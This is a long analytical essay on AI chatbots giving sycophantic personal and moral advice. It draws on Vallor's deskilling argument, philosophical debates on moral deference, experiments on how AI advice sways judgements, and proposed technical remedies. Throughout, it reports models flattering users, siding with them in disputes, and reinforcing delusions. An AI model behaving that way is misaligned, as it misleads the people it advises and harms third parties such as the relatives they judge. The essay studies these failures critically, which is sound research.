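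Vallor could reply in several ways. In her book, she accepts that models can create new things and denies only that they express anything. In her 2021 essay *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, she asked what purpose thinking would still have once "unthinking machines" could generate and test new hypotheses. Her answer was understanding, which she describes as a lifelong labour that people share. GPT-3, the OpenAI model she discussed, could write an essay on machine consciousness but could not keep to one position for more than a few sentences. Newer systems have passed at least part of this test of understanding by producing long proofs, which have to be coherent from beginning to end. She could still answer that producing a proof does not make a system a participant in a shared human world. She has also said that she does not oppose the idea of machine minds in principle.

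The proofs refute the general claim that AI can only reproduce the past, but they are weak evidence about personal advice. A checker can reject a faulty step in a proof however much the reader likes it, but no comparable check exists for advice about the woman's quarrel. Vallor's argument is therefore stronger as the narrower claim that a chatbot is more likely to return familiar opinions, including the user's own, when nobody can check its answer.

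### Human advisers also repeat the past

Most human advice repeats something the adviser once heard, as when a grandmother says that one should never go to bed angry, and much of it is sound. If reliance on the past disqualified an adviser, it would disqualify everyone.

In her interview with Nautilus, Vallor replies that people are "not locked into the patterns we've ingested", because they can rearrange them and make new moral claims. Machines, she says, recirculate the same patterns with slight variations. The mathematical proofs weaken her claim about machines. Her claim about people is true of humanity as a whole, since somebody had to be the first to argue against slavery, but few people need a new moral principle to settle a family quarrel.

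Vallor could give a better reply, one that does not depend on whether machines can be original. The woman's friends draw on different pasts when they advise her. One has a brother of her own, another grew up in a family where nobody was ever on time, and each will have to face the woman again if the advice turns out badly. Millions of people who consult the same model receive variations on one reflection, which gives more weight to widely recorded views.

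Vallor's argument works less well for people whose surroundings offer little variety, such as the rural participant in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues who expected her neighbours to be more prejudiced than a chatbot. A language model is trained on records of the experiences of many people she could never have met. The mirror may therefore show her more ways to live than her neighbours do, even if somebody has already tried all of them.

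### Do people mistake the reflection for a mind?

In *Review of The AI Mirror by Shannon Vallor*, the philosopher Story (2024) expects people to correct this confusion themselves as they get used to the technology. He gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, who believed the faked Cottingley photographs of fairies were real. People later learned what a photograph can and cannot prove, and Story thinks they will learn the limits of chatbots the same way.

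Some evidence supports him, since readers in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues already doubted that an AI could share their feelings. But knowing a chatbot's limits may not be enough, because labeling advice as AI-generated did not make it less influential in the study by Cheng and colleagues. The comparison with photographs is also imperfect, because the public could learn from the fairy pictures after somebody exposed them, and that may never happen with a chatbot's unfair verdict about a user's brother.

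Other researchers deny that there is a confusion to correct. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's models, says that people understand language much as the models do. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer have suggested that the systems might be an unfamiliar kind of mind. Vallor rejects Hinton's comparison and is sceptical of the other suggestion. But her argument about skill does not depend on this dispute, because people lose practice at judging whenever they let someone or something else judge for them, whatever they believe about it.

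### Does judgement fade?

There is little evidence for the claim about practice. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature on moral deskilling is conceptual. It mentions one classroom study, without full random assignment, that found a modest association between AI and development. According to the review, this result is consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work.

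The studies of advice do not supply the missing evidence, because someone can think a suggestion through carefully and then follow it. The Claude users who regretted sending scripted messages failed to use their judgement on one occasion, but they could still tell that the messages were wrong, so their regret is no evidence that they had lost it.

Researchers could test the claim by having some people write their own difficult messages for six months while others send a chatbot's drafts. Everyone would then write one message without help, and the recipients would judge the messages without knowing which group each writer had been in. A third group who wrote their own drafts and asked a chatbot to criticise them would also be useful, since Vallor's 2015 paper allows for technology that builds moral skill.

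### When losing a skill means losing agency

*The AI Bargain* (2026) compares moral deskilling with the effect of satellite navigation on map reading. The comparison makes the idea easy to grasp. One objection is that people who cannot read a map still choose where to go and may travel more than they otherwise would, so they have gained freedom despite losing a skill.

In her 2021 essay, Vallor discusses the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances by extending what people can do without thinking. She agrees that giving up elementary mental work often lets people take on more demanding work, and mentions the needless panic over calculators in schools. She also considers it fine to leave mundane decisions to AI, but asks which kinds of thinking people should keep.

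People use moral judgement to decide what to delegate and whether the result is any good, which is a reason to treat its loss differently from the loss of a skill like map reading. A driver who cannot read a map will notice when he has arrived in the wrong town, but someone who can no longer tell what a good apology requires may not notice that a bad one has gone out in his name. Vallor does not put the argument in quite these terms.

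The reason applies to only some of what the brother delegates. If he knows exactly what he did wrong but writes clumsily, a chatbot that improves his sentences takes over a skill more like map reading. He loses agency only if he also lets the chatbot decide what he did wrong and what he owes his sister. Even then, the loss may be limited to one part of his life.

Delegation can also free time for better judgement elsewhere. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that a focus on virtue and self-reflection could turn the loss of technical skills into a gain in humanistic ones. But it warns that people may always delegate the same task first and so lose that skill completely. Writing apologies is a likely example, because it is unpleasant and easy to hand over. The paper offers no certain remedy, since people often have good reason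 to use a system that frees up a lot of judgement.

In her essay on superhuman AI, Vallor cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who described how cooking revived as a creative and social activity after the microwave had made it unnecessary. She hopes human thinking will revive in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, because people can taste the difference between a home-cooked meal and a reheated one, but someone who receives a fluent apology may never learn whether a person or an AI wrote it.

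Story raises a different objection, that mirrors can help people make themselves. Memoirs and historical fiction also show people images of their past, and a person who sees why she keeps reacting the same way is freer to react differently. He thinks Vallor spends too little time on what AI could contribute here. A chatbot might point out that the woman has described three quarrels this year and blamed someone else for each. Vallor could accept this, since she told The Good Robot that she wants "better kinds of mirrors" and does not want to break the existing ones. Such a mirror would have to show the woman something she had not put there, which a sycophantic chatbot rarely does.

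### What Vallor recommends

Vallor wants AI to take over dangerous or tedious work, such as environmental clean-up and tax forms, and to help analyse complex systems such as the climate. She proposes measuring companies by their long-term contribution to people's lives as well as their share price. She also suggests tying tax relief for wealthy corporations and investors to how much they improve health, sustainability and social trust. She wants schools to revive the love of learning instead of training children to produce expected answers. Finally, she suggests using AI to expose corruption, and asks voters to reward politicians who take risks for openness and integrity.

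*AI & relationships* quotes questions from Vallor's book for the people responsible for AI that helps with decisions. Developers should ask which kinds of thinking a system duplicates and whether people ought to keep them. Organisations that deploy the system should ask how it could preserve or expand the room for human reasoning. Researchers should ask how computing power could give more people access to that reasoning. According to Story, Vallor also wants designers to pay more attention to restraint, restoration and care.

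Vallor's proposals are broad. Smith and Bakiner note that she offers little guidance on governance, although they think this would be a lot to ask of one book. Her questions can still help distinguish between some products. Few people would miss the thinking that a program does for them when it fills in a tax form. But if a program tells a woman whether to forgive her brother, it takes over thinking that Vallor would probably want her to keep, and its developers would need to explain how it leaves her room to reason.

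The University of Oslo's announcement of the lecture *Reclaiming the Art of the Humane* presents the same choice as a question of whether ethical AI should aim for machines that are humane towards people or machines that help people become more humane themselves. An empathic chatbot can comfort the woman without making her any fairer to her brother. To help her become fairer, it may have to ask about him when she would rather talk about herself, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that many users would prefer a more agreeable chatbot.

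## When accepting a machine's moral judgement costs a person their own

Vallor's argument about moral deskilling concerns people who hand over moral questions for years. Philosophers who study moral deference ask whether people lose something by doing this even once, and even if the answer is right. Moral deference means adopting a moral judgement because an adviser made it, not because one grasps the reasons. Most of the debate is about human advisers, such as friends or priests.

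The woman from the birthday dinner can take a friend's word that the trains were running late that evening. It seems odder for her to take the friend's word that she treated her brother badly. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks why this should be odd if trusting the friend would give her knowledge.

### What a borrowed judgement lacks

Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the woman this time that, however late her brother was, she owes him an apology for scolding him in front of the guests. She believes it, rings him and apologises. According to Hills, she has done the right thing and may even know that it was right, but she lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why it was right.

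Hills defines this understanding as a set of abilities. If the reason for the apology is that the woman humiliated her brother when she could have spoken to him privately, someone who understands this can usually:

1. follow another person's explanation of why she owes the apology;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out from the humiliation that she owes an apology;
4. reach the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as mocking a colleague's mistake in a meeting;
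5. name the humiliation as the reason when told that she owes an apology;
6. name the right reason in the similar case too.

A bare verdict supplies none of these abilities. People mostly acquire them through practice, as they learn to swim.

Hills thinks this matters partly because someone with these abilities can judge the next case correctly. She also thinks it matters for moral worth, which an action has when a person does the right thing for the right reasons. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but she denies that his action has moral worth, because the reasons that make honesty right played no part in his choice.

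The loss is easier to see in an apology than in giving correct change, because an apology is partly meant to show that the person understands what they did. If a woman apologises to her brother and can only repeat a chatbot's verdict when he asks what she is sorry for, he has reason to doubt the apology.

Other pessimists about deference describe the loss differently. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, focuses on character. On his view, virtue requires beliefs, feelings and motives that fit together, and the woman may accept the verdict while feeling only resentment as she dials. Hills answers that the feelings may follow later and that a true judgement is a reasonable first step. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the main pessimist explanations, including the one based on understanding, but defends a moderate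 pessimism of her own.

Hills thinks deferring is usually less than ideal but not always wrong, and she allows many exceptions. Children may defer, and so may adults with good reason to think their own judgement is biased. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he should believe the women who point it out. Even a virtuous person may ask for advice, as long as she weighs it herself.

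### The case for deferring

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that nothing is wrong with moral deference as such. People ask for moral advice because they suspect that they are biased or because someone else is better at a certain kind of judgement. In one of her examples, an engaged couple wonder whether they can fairly ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more towards the wedding. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust.

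The woman's apology looks better from this point of view. She is angry, she spent weeks planning the dinner, and she would rather not apologise. Hills would like her to think the verdict through, but Sliwa warns that further reflection can give a biased person a chance to rationalise away good advice. If the woman weighs the reasons for ten minutes, she may talk herself out of calling her brother, whereas if she trusts the verdict, he gets the apology she owes him.

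David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a better judge. For example, if the woman judges her own quarrels correctly 60% of the time and her adviser judges them correctly 80% of the time, deferring would cut her risk of error from 40% to 20%. If she insisted on her own judgement, she would expose her brother to twice the risk for the sake of her own understanding. Howell accepts much of this, allowing that deference could be second best and still be what people should almost always do when they cannot easily find the answer themselves.

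Sliwa also explains the cases that make deference look bad. A man who rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, ringing is the best thing he can do. In another case, Eleanor believes a friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Her mistake is to rely on one person about a question on which equally thoughtful people disagree. Others ask for advice only so they can blame the adviser later.

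The argument from bias works only if the adviser does not share the bias. A sycophantic chatbot does share it, because it tends to adopt the user's view. If it always repeated the woman's first opinion, it would be right 60% of the time, exactly as often as she is, but she might believe that she had reduced her risk of error from 40% to 20%. Defenders of deference therefore have as much reason as the pessimists to object to such a chatbot.

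### Two proposals for artificial moral advisers

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would apply the user's own values. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) connects the proposal with the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is dispassionate, consistent and free of human bias. The design is meant to protect the user's agency by letting her choose the values, which the machine then applies more consistently than she would. If the woman had told the adviser that nobody should humiliate a relative in public, it would remind her of this after the dinner.

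A sycophantic model would defeat this design by choosing whichever of her values put her in the right. On the evening of the quarrel, she talks about punctuality and respect for their mother, and doesn't mention her brother's feelings. The model could take these remarks as her values and logically conclude that her brother was at fault. She would then think she had followed her principles, although the model had only justified her mood. Myers and Everett note that a main attraction of such advisers is impartial advice, which users would not get from a "parrot" that repeats what they already think.

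Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020. It would ask the woman questions, such as what she would have wanted her brother to do if she had been the one who was late. It would also supply facts, clarify concepts, point out faulty logic and advise her on how to carry out her decision, but it would leave the moral verdict to her. She would then have no judgement to defer to, and she would practise the abilities Hills describes by answering the questions.

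A drawback of this protection is that someone too angry to judge fairly may also answer the assistant's questions unfairly, and the assistant offers no verdict of its own to weigh against hers. A sycophantic assistant could also ask only how hurt she felt. That would still do less damage than sycophantic advice, because she would be less likely to mistake her own answers for an outside opinion.

An adviser that gives a verdict and then works through the reasons with the user falls between the two designs. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them if the exchange is cooperative and not merely deferential. For this to work, users have to think about the reasons as well as the verdict.

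### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in three studies of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

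In the first study, 189 UK participants read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants' answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

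The second study let 490 people try a good or bad adviser for themselves. They answered a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then answered the dilemma again with its advice. The researchers had told the model to be useless for half of the participants. For example, it advised one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower, but its selfish advice on the dilemma moved their answers by about 18 points, as much as the same advice from the good version.

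Participants might have ignored the source because they were judging the reasons. The third study tested this with 663 people and three versions of the selfish advice. One gave good reasons, another gave a recommendation and restated the dilemma, and the last gave absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the published averages, but the difference from the bare recommendation was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option. The researchers had not predicted this backfire when they preregistered the study, and they advise caution about it.

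Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer if the advice "seems good enough", meaning that they check it for obvious faults and, if they find none, move towards the recommendation without examining the case for it. This is plausible, but the restated dilemma reminded participants that the laptop would fetch $300, the main reason to break the promise. They already knew this, but the reminder may have given it more weight. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so it cannot show exactly how much of the change the recommendation caused.

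An experiment with a very different dilemma supports their conclusion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Everyone first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, with or without a supporting argument. Half were told that the advice came from a "moral advisor".

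| Stated source | Argument included? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The recommendation had a large effect, but neither the argument nor the stated source had a significant one. ChatGPT's advice seems to have been slightly more effective without the argument, though this may be due to chance. Few people face such a choice, and a dilemma with no comfortable answer may make them unusually willing to take advice. The result is therefore more useful for testing the effect of arguments than for estimating how far a chatbot could change someone's view of a relative.

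### How people can distrust an adviser and still follow it

People consistently say they trust machines less than humans on moral questions. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants, who read advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. In the first two studies, participants trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice, were less willing to rely on it again, and blamed people more for following it. Even when they agreed with the AI, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human.

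Participants also expected an AI to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person or neglect a relative for the greater good. They generally had less trust in advisers who gave such advice. But they trusted an adviser of either kind more when they agreed with its advice, so a sycophantic chatbot could overcome their initial distrust by agreeing with them.

Lower trust does not reliably protect people from influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their moral judgements towards an AI's advice. Similarly, in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label lowered people's trust in a reply but not its effect on their view of a dispute.

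These findings are compatible because people can distrust an adviser in general and still accept one of its recommendations. A trust rating measures their opinion of the adviser, while a judgement about the laptop concerns a single recommendation, which may look sensible whoever wrote it.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that lets them escape a painful choice, then justify having followed it. Among participants who had followed reasoned advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who believed it came from a moral adviser (2.79 out of 6, compared with 3.19), but found the same advice more plausible (4.31, compared with 3.79). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who found the advice plausible were also more likely to follow it.

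People may also be readier to take advice that suits them. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice changed answers more than altruistic advice did. In the experiment reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), participants could earn money by lying. Advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made them more dishonest when it encouraged lying, but its advice to be honest had no effect. The woman would likewise be readier to accept a chatbot's advice if it told her she need not apologise.

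People may not notice that advice has influenced them. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, participants largely said that the AI had not affected their answers. Those who had read good reasons said they had rethought their answers more than those who had read none, although their answers had not changed significantly more.

People sometimes agree less with a judgement because they believe it comes from a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had people guess whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a moral choice. People agreed less with the justifications they attributed to AI, whoever had written them. Asking them to guess the author may have drawn their attention to it, and they may have attributed some arguments to a machine because they disliked them.

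### AI advice compared with a professional ethicist's

The case for deferring depends on whether a machine can be a better judge than the user. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style.

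In a 2023 pilot study, participants chose the more useful of two replies without knowing who had written them. Overall, they chose the AI's reply 57% of the time. People recruited online chose it 59.6% of the time, ethics experts 55.5% and business students 51.3%. The results for experts and students did not differ significantly from an even split. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts have a preference.

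The main study had 642 participants. Those who saw only a dilemma said they would prefer advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who saw both replies, correctly labelled, found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases, and without labels the figure was 53.7%. Reading the advice may have reduced people's reluctance, but the question had also changed, from whom they would rather ask to which reply was more useful. The question was the same with and without labels, and labelling lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points.

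In four dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice than before. Appiah had given clear instructions in these cases, while the AI's replies were more abstract. This fits the idea that people want an adviser to settle the matter, although four dilemmas are too few to establish it.

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah attributed the results to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. If Appiah is right, a reader might prefer the AI's answer because it is familiar and well written. The experiment cannot rule this out because it measured how useful readers found the answers and had no independent standard of correctness.

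The readers were also judging someone else's problem, so the study did not test whether GPT-4 would take a user's side in the user's own quarrel, where sycophancy matters most. It shows that a language model can write advice that outsiders value about as highly as a professional's, but not that the model would judge the woman's conduct fairly if she asked the question herself.

### Consequences for both sides of the debate

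Pessimists can point to evidence that people often move towards a recommendation without needing reasons for it. This is close to the deference that Hills criticises, and in everyday dilemmas people did not need to trust the source. But the shifts in the third study by Landes and colleagues were small, at 7 to 10 points out of 100. Most people seem to have combined the advice with their own view instead of giving up that view. They were also judging invented dilemmas, whereas three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem in the British trial said they had acted on the advice.

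None of these experiments measured whether people understood less after taking advice. Researchers could test this with tasks based on Hills's list of abilities. After participants receive advice about the laptop, they could be asked to judge a new case of a broken promise without help and explain their answer. Researchers could then compare people who had received a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons, or only questions. Such a test might also reveal value judgement distortion, which people are unlikely to report in a chat if they have accepted the chatbot's verdict as their own.

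The results pose a different problem for defenders of deference. They can accept that people follow advice without examining the reasons, because that is what deferring means. But Sliwa's argument requires some grounds for thinking the adviser is better placed to judge, and participants followed AdviceAI's selfish advice just as closely after it had recommended interpretive dance. An earlier study, *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022), similarly found that people trusted an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning facts about it that warranted distrust.

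In December 2022, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the question was worded. By the time of the bridge experiment it no longer took a side, but anyone who had followed its earlier advice was letting an almost arbitrary answer decide for them.

The absurd reasons did put people off, so they were not following the AI blindly. But being wary of absurd reasons is unlikely to help the woman with the quarrel, because a chatbot that takes her side can give sensible reasons for an unfair verdict.

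## Changing how the model gives advice

Users can't easily detect an unfair verdict that comes with sensible reasons, so many researchers try to change the model's replies. They can train the model differently, change the instructions it receives before a conversation, reword the user's message, or check a draft reply before the user sees it. Each method has reduced sycophancy in at least one test. But most of these tests used questions with known answers, and a model can become less agreeable without becoming fairer.

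### Why less agreement is not enough

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed. Suppose, as before, that a chatbot affirms 90% of people who are in the right, and that the woman from the birthday dinner starts out 50% confident that she was right. The table applies Bayes' rule to two hypothetical ways of halving the 51%.

| Chatbot | Affirms people in the right | Affirms people in the wrong | Her confidence if it agrees | Her confidence if it objects |
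|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 51% | 64% | 17% |
| Half as likely to affirm anyone | 45% | 25.5% | 64% | 42% |
| Half as likely to affirm people in the wrong | 90% | 25.5% | 78% | 12% |

Developers overcorrect if they make a chatbot half as likely to affirm users, whether they are right or wrong. Its agreement is then exactly as strong evidence that a user is right as it was before, but its objections are much weaker evidence that a user is wrong, because it now withholds approval from more than half of the users who are right. If a study reports only how far agreement fell, readers can't tell whether the chatbot became fairer or just harsher.

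### Training on disagreement

Developers can train a model on examples in which the right reply contradicts the user. Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google tried this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They turned sentences from public datasets into true or false claims and added an invented user with an opinion about each one. The opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, so a model could do well only by ignoring it. After brief training on these examples, the models repeated users' opinions less often.

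The method needs a correct answer for every example, and nobody has one for the quarrel with the brother. Developers could use verdicts from a Reddit forum instead, but the model would then learn that forum's norms.

Another option is to change the reward. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters preferred the reply that took the woman's side, which gave it a lead of 0.41 in the preference model's score. Strong training (β = 5) turned that lead into an agreeable reply 88% of the time, up from 50%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, who analysed this amplification, also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents it. With a penalty c, the odds of the agreeable reply grow by

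e^(β × (0.41 − c))

A penalty of 0.41 keeps the model's rate of deferring to users at the 50% it learned in pretraining. A penalty of 0.2 is too weak, and the rate rises to 74%. If developers choose 0.6 to be safe, the rate falls to 28%, even for users who were right. The right penalty therefore depends on how biased the raters were, which is hard to measure when nobody knows the correct answer.

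*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the bias directly from the preference model. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing, and cancelled it. They then counted how often a preference model that had favoured the correct answer switched to the user's wrong one. Across five models and four question sets, the rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 comparisons, roughly halving in the best cases (for example, from 36.5% to 16.0%). It rose significantly in one, from 75.6% to 88.7%, and showed no significant change in the other seven.

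The same paper also tracks how often a user's correct suggestion leads a model to fix a wrong answer. This matters because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that disabling the weights that support sycophancy also weakens a model's ability to accept corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve this ability. In a conversation about the dinner, the woman might mention on the second day that her brother had been sitting with a sick friend. An overcorrected chatbot could treat this as pressure and keep its first answer.

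#### Asking for ratings later

Raters usually judge a reply right after reading it, before anyone knows how the advice will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on judgements made after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a recommended product had the feature the buyer needed. In a test with human users, people reached their goals more often with these models than with models trained on immediate feedback, and were more satisfied.

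Later ratings would probably catch some mistakes in personal advice and miss others, because it is harder to tell whether advice worked than whether a product did. In Anthropic's records, users gave poor ratings to conversations that led them to act against their own values, but above-average ratings to those that left them with a false belief. If the woman waits for her brother's call and he never rings, she may regret the advice or take his silence as proof that the chatbot was right about him.

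### Telling the model not to agree

The easiest remedy is an instruction, which developers can add without retraining the model and users can type themselves. Georgia Tech researchers tested one in a simulation of chatbots and delusional beliefs. Jason Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") (2026) reports that telling the chatbot not to simply agree reduced the replies that went along with a delusion by 73.8%.

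This is a relative reduction. If a chatbot had gone along with the delusion in 40 of 100 replies, it would still do so in about 10, and each of those could do harm. The figure also does not measure how often the instruction makes a chatbot doubt people whose fears are justified, such as a woman whose former partner really is following her.

Instructions can have a much smaller effect in ordinary disputes than in cases of delusion. In Naveed and Fain's test, where both parties gave their side of the story, telling the model to judge claims on their merits made it only about a quarter less likely to clear both. Delusions may be easier to resist because the model can recognise an implausible belief, while each side of a quarrel usually sounds plausible.

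*SyPS* (2026) offers a way to test instructions on personal situations. It presents each situation in eight versions and scores each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 1. In some versions, the user sounds certain, hesitant or upset, asks for validation, or mentions that other people agree. Another adds an instruction to judge independently. The facts stay the same, so any consistent difference in scores comes from how the user put the question. If a chatbot sides with a woman against her brother when she sounds upset but not when she sounds calm, it is responding to her mood, not to anything he did.

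### Turning statements into questions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared how models respond to questions and to statements of the same idea, such as "Was I right to tell my brother off?" and "I was right to tell my brother off." The models were considerably more sycophantic towards statements. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which presents another method of measuring and reducing the influence of framing, notes that first-person wording made the effect stronger.

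Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* describes a study of 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rephrasing statements as questions reduced "agreement bias" by 24%. If a model had sided with users in 50 of 100 replies, that would leave 38 if the 24% is a relative reduction, or 26 if it means percentage points.

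The woman can rephrase her message as a question, or the developer can have the model do it before answering. Dubois and colleagues found that having the model rephrase the message worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. This is probably because base models already defer to claims in a prompt, and a question contains one fewer claim.

But turning her last sentence into a question doesn't change the rest of her story. The chatbot still has her account that he came two hours late after she had spent weeks planning, but not his reason for being late. Some questions also contain an opinion, as in "I was right, wasn't I?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compares 106 language models on such tag questions. A program that rewrites messages would need to remove the tag as well as check for a question mark.

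Rewriting a user's statement as a question can also remove evidence along with the pressure to agree. If a user writes "I am certain he took money from my account", her certainty may rest on a bank statement, and the question "Did he take money from my account?" would leave that certainty out.

### Checking the draft

A developer can also have a second model check each reply before the user sees it. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that does this. It combines a classifier that detects persuasion tactics in the user's messages, a risk score that limits how much of the context the model can use, and a critic that rejects sycophantic drafts and sends them back for rewriting. On 437 questions about common misconceptions, the system reduced sycophantic answers from 9.6% to 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0% to 14.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

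The additional steps take time and computing power. A more serious problem is that the test questions had correct answers, whereas a critic reading a draft about the birthday dinner cannot look up who was right. Checking each sentence for truth would not be enough either, because a chatbot can support a false belief by choosing which true things to mention, as The Decoder explains in its article on the simulations of delusional spirals.

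A critic could still check whether the draft mentions the brother's point of view, asks for a missing fact, or gives a verdict based only on one person's account. It is much easier to verify that a draft followed the instruction "ask why he was late before giving a verdict" than "be fair to the brother". The title of *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of whether a self-reflection chatbot followed its instructions in a randomised trial, fits this approach.

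### Keeping the empathy and dropping the endorsement

The chatbot's original reply to the woman was roughly this:

> Your anger makes sense after weeks of planning. Coming so late was disrespectful, and you were entitled to say so.

A reply with the same warmth but no verdict might be:

> You put weeks into this dinner, and those two hours of waiting must have been miserable. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell you yet who was right. Did he say why he was late? How would he describe what you said to him in front of the guests?

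The new first sentence describes her feelings, which she can check for herself. It avoids "makes sense" because she could easily take that to mean "is justified". Shah calls validation followed by correction a failure in its own right, and on a factual question the sympathy may soften the correction so much that the user misses it. In a personal conversation, the sympathy can stay if it concerns only what she felt.

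The second sentence tells her that the account is incomplete, but is of little use without the questions that follow. *SWAYed by False Premises* cites research in which sycophantic replies changed people's decisions even when the model claimed to be reasoning neutrally. The chatbot asks about the delay before giving a verdict because the reason could change its answer. If her brother had been with a sick friend, the chatbot could say in its next reply that she probably owes him an apology. If he is late every year and never explains, it could call her complaint fair and still suggest making it in private next time.

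This takes the woman time, and she may stop before answering. She may also want only comfort that evening, not advice, in which case the first sentence is enough.

Requiring the model to always raise the other person's view could do harm. The model should not ask someone whose partner hits her how he would describe the evening, because the question implies that she may be to blame. Developers would have to train the model to recognise such cases, and it would sometimes miss them.

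The evidence for this kind of reply is mostly indirect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on people's own conflicts, the chatbot that more often mentioned the other person also condemned the user, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The Socratic assistant is still a proposal by philosophers.

### Hall and Hart's three chatbots

A study by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior*, published online in October 2026, tested what people make of a chatbot that pushes back. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee describes the results:

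| Chatbot | How participants reacted |
|---|---|
| Validating | Liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again |
| Challenging | Felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further |
| Default | Similar to the validating chatbot in liking, enjoyment and effort |

Hall and Hart treat the longer and more developed replies as signs of cognitive engagement, the effort people put into thinking a problem through. This is better evidence than the feeling of having learned something, because it is based on what participants wrote. But people can put in effort without being fair. They may write more when a chatbot contradicts them because they are defending themselves, and the woman could write three careful paragraphs on why her brother deserved it.

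Earlier experiments left open whether ordinary chatbots resemble the agreeable versions that researchers build for their studies. The default chatbot's result shows that at least one popular model did on these measures. This fits the experiments in which a neutral chatbot affected people's views of a conflict about as much as a sycophantic one.

A common objection to all these remedies is that users prefer agreement, and the study confirms that they do. Hall and Hart ask whether AI makes people's thinking lax or people's wish for validation makes AI lax, and Lee reports that they lean towards the second explanation. Their experiment cannot show how much of a commercial chatbot's behaviour comes from this preference, because they assigned the chatbots themselves and did not observe how developers train them.

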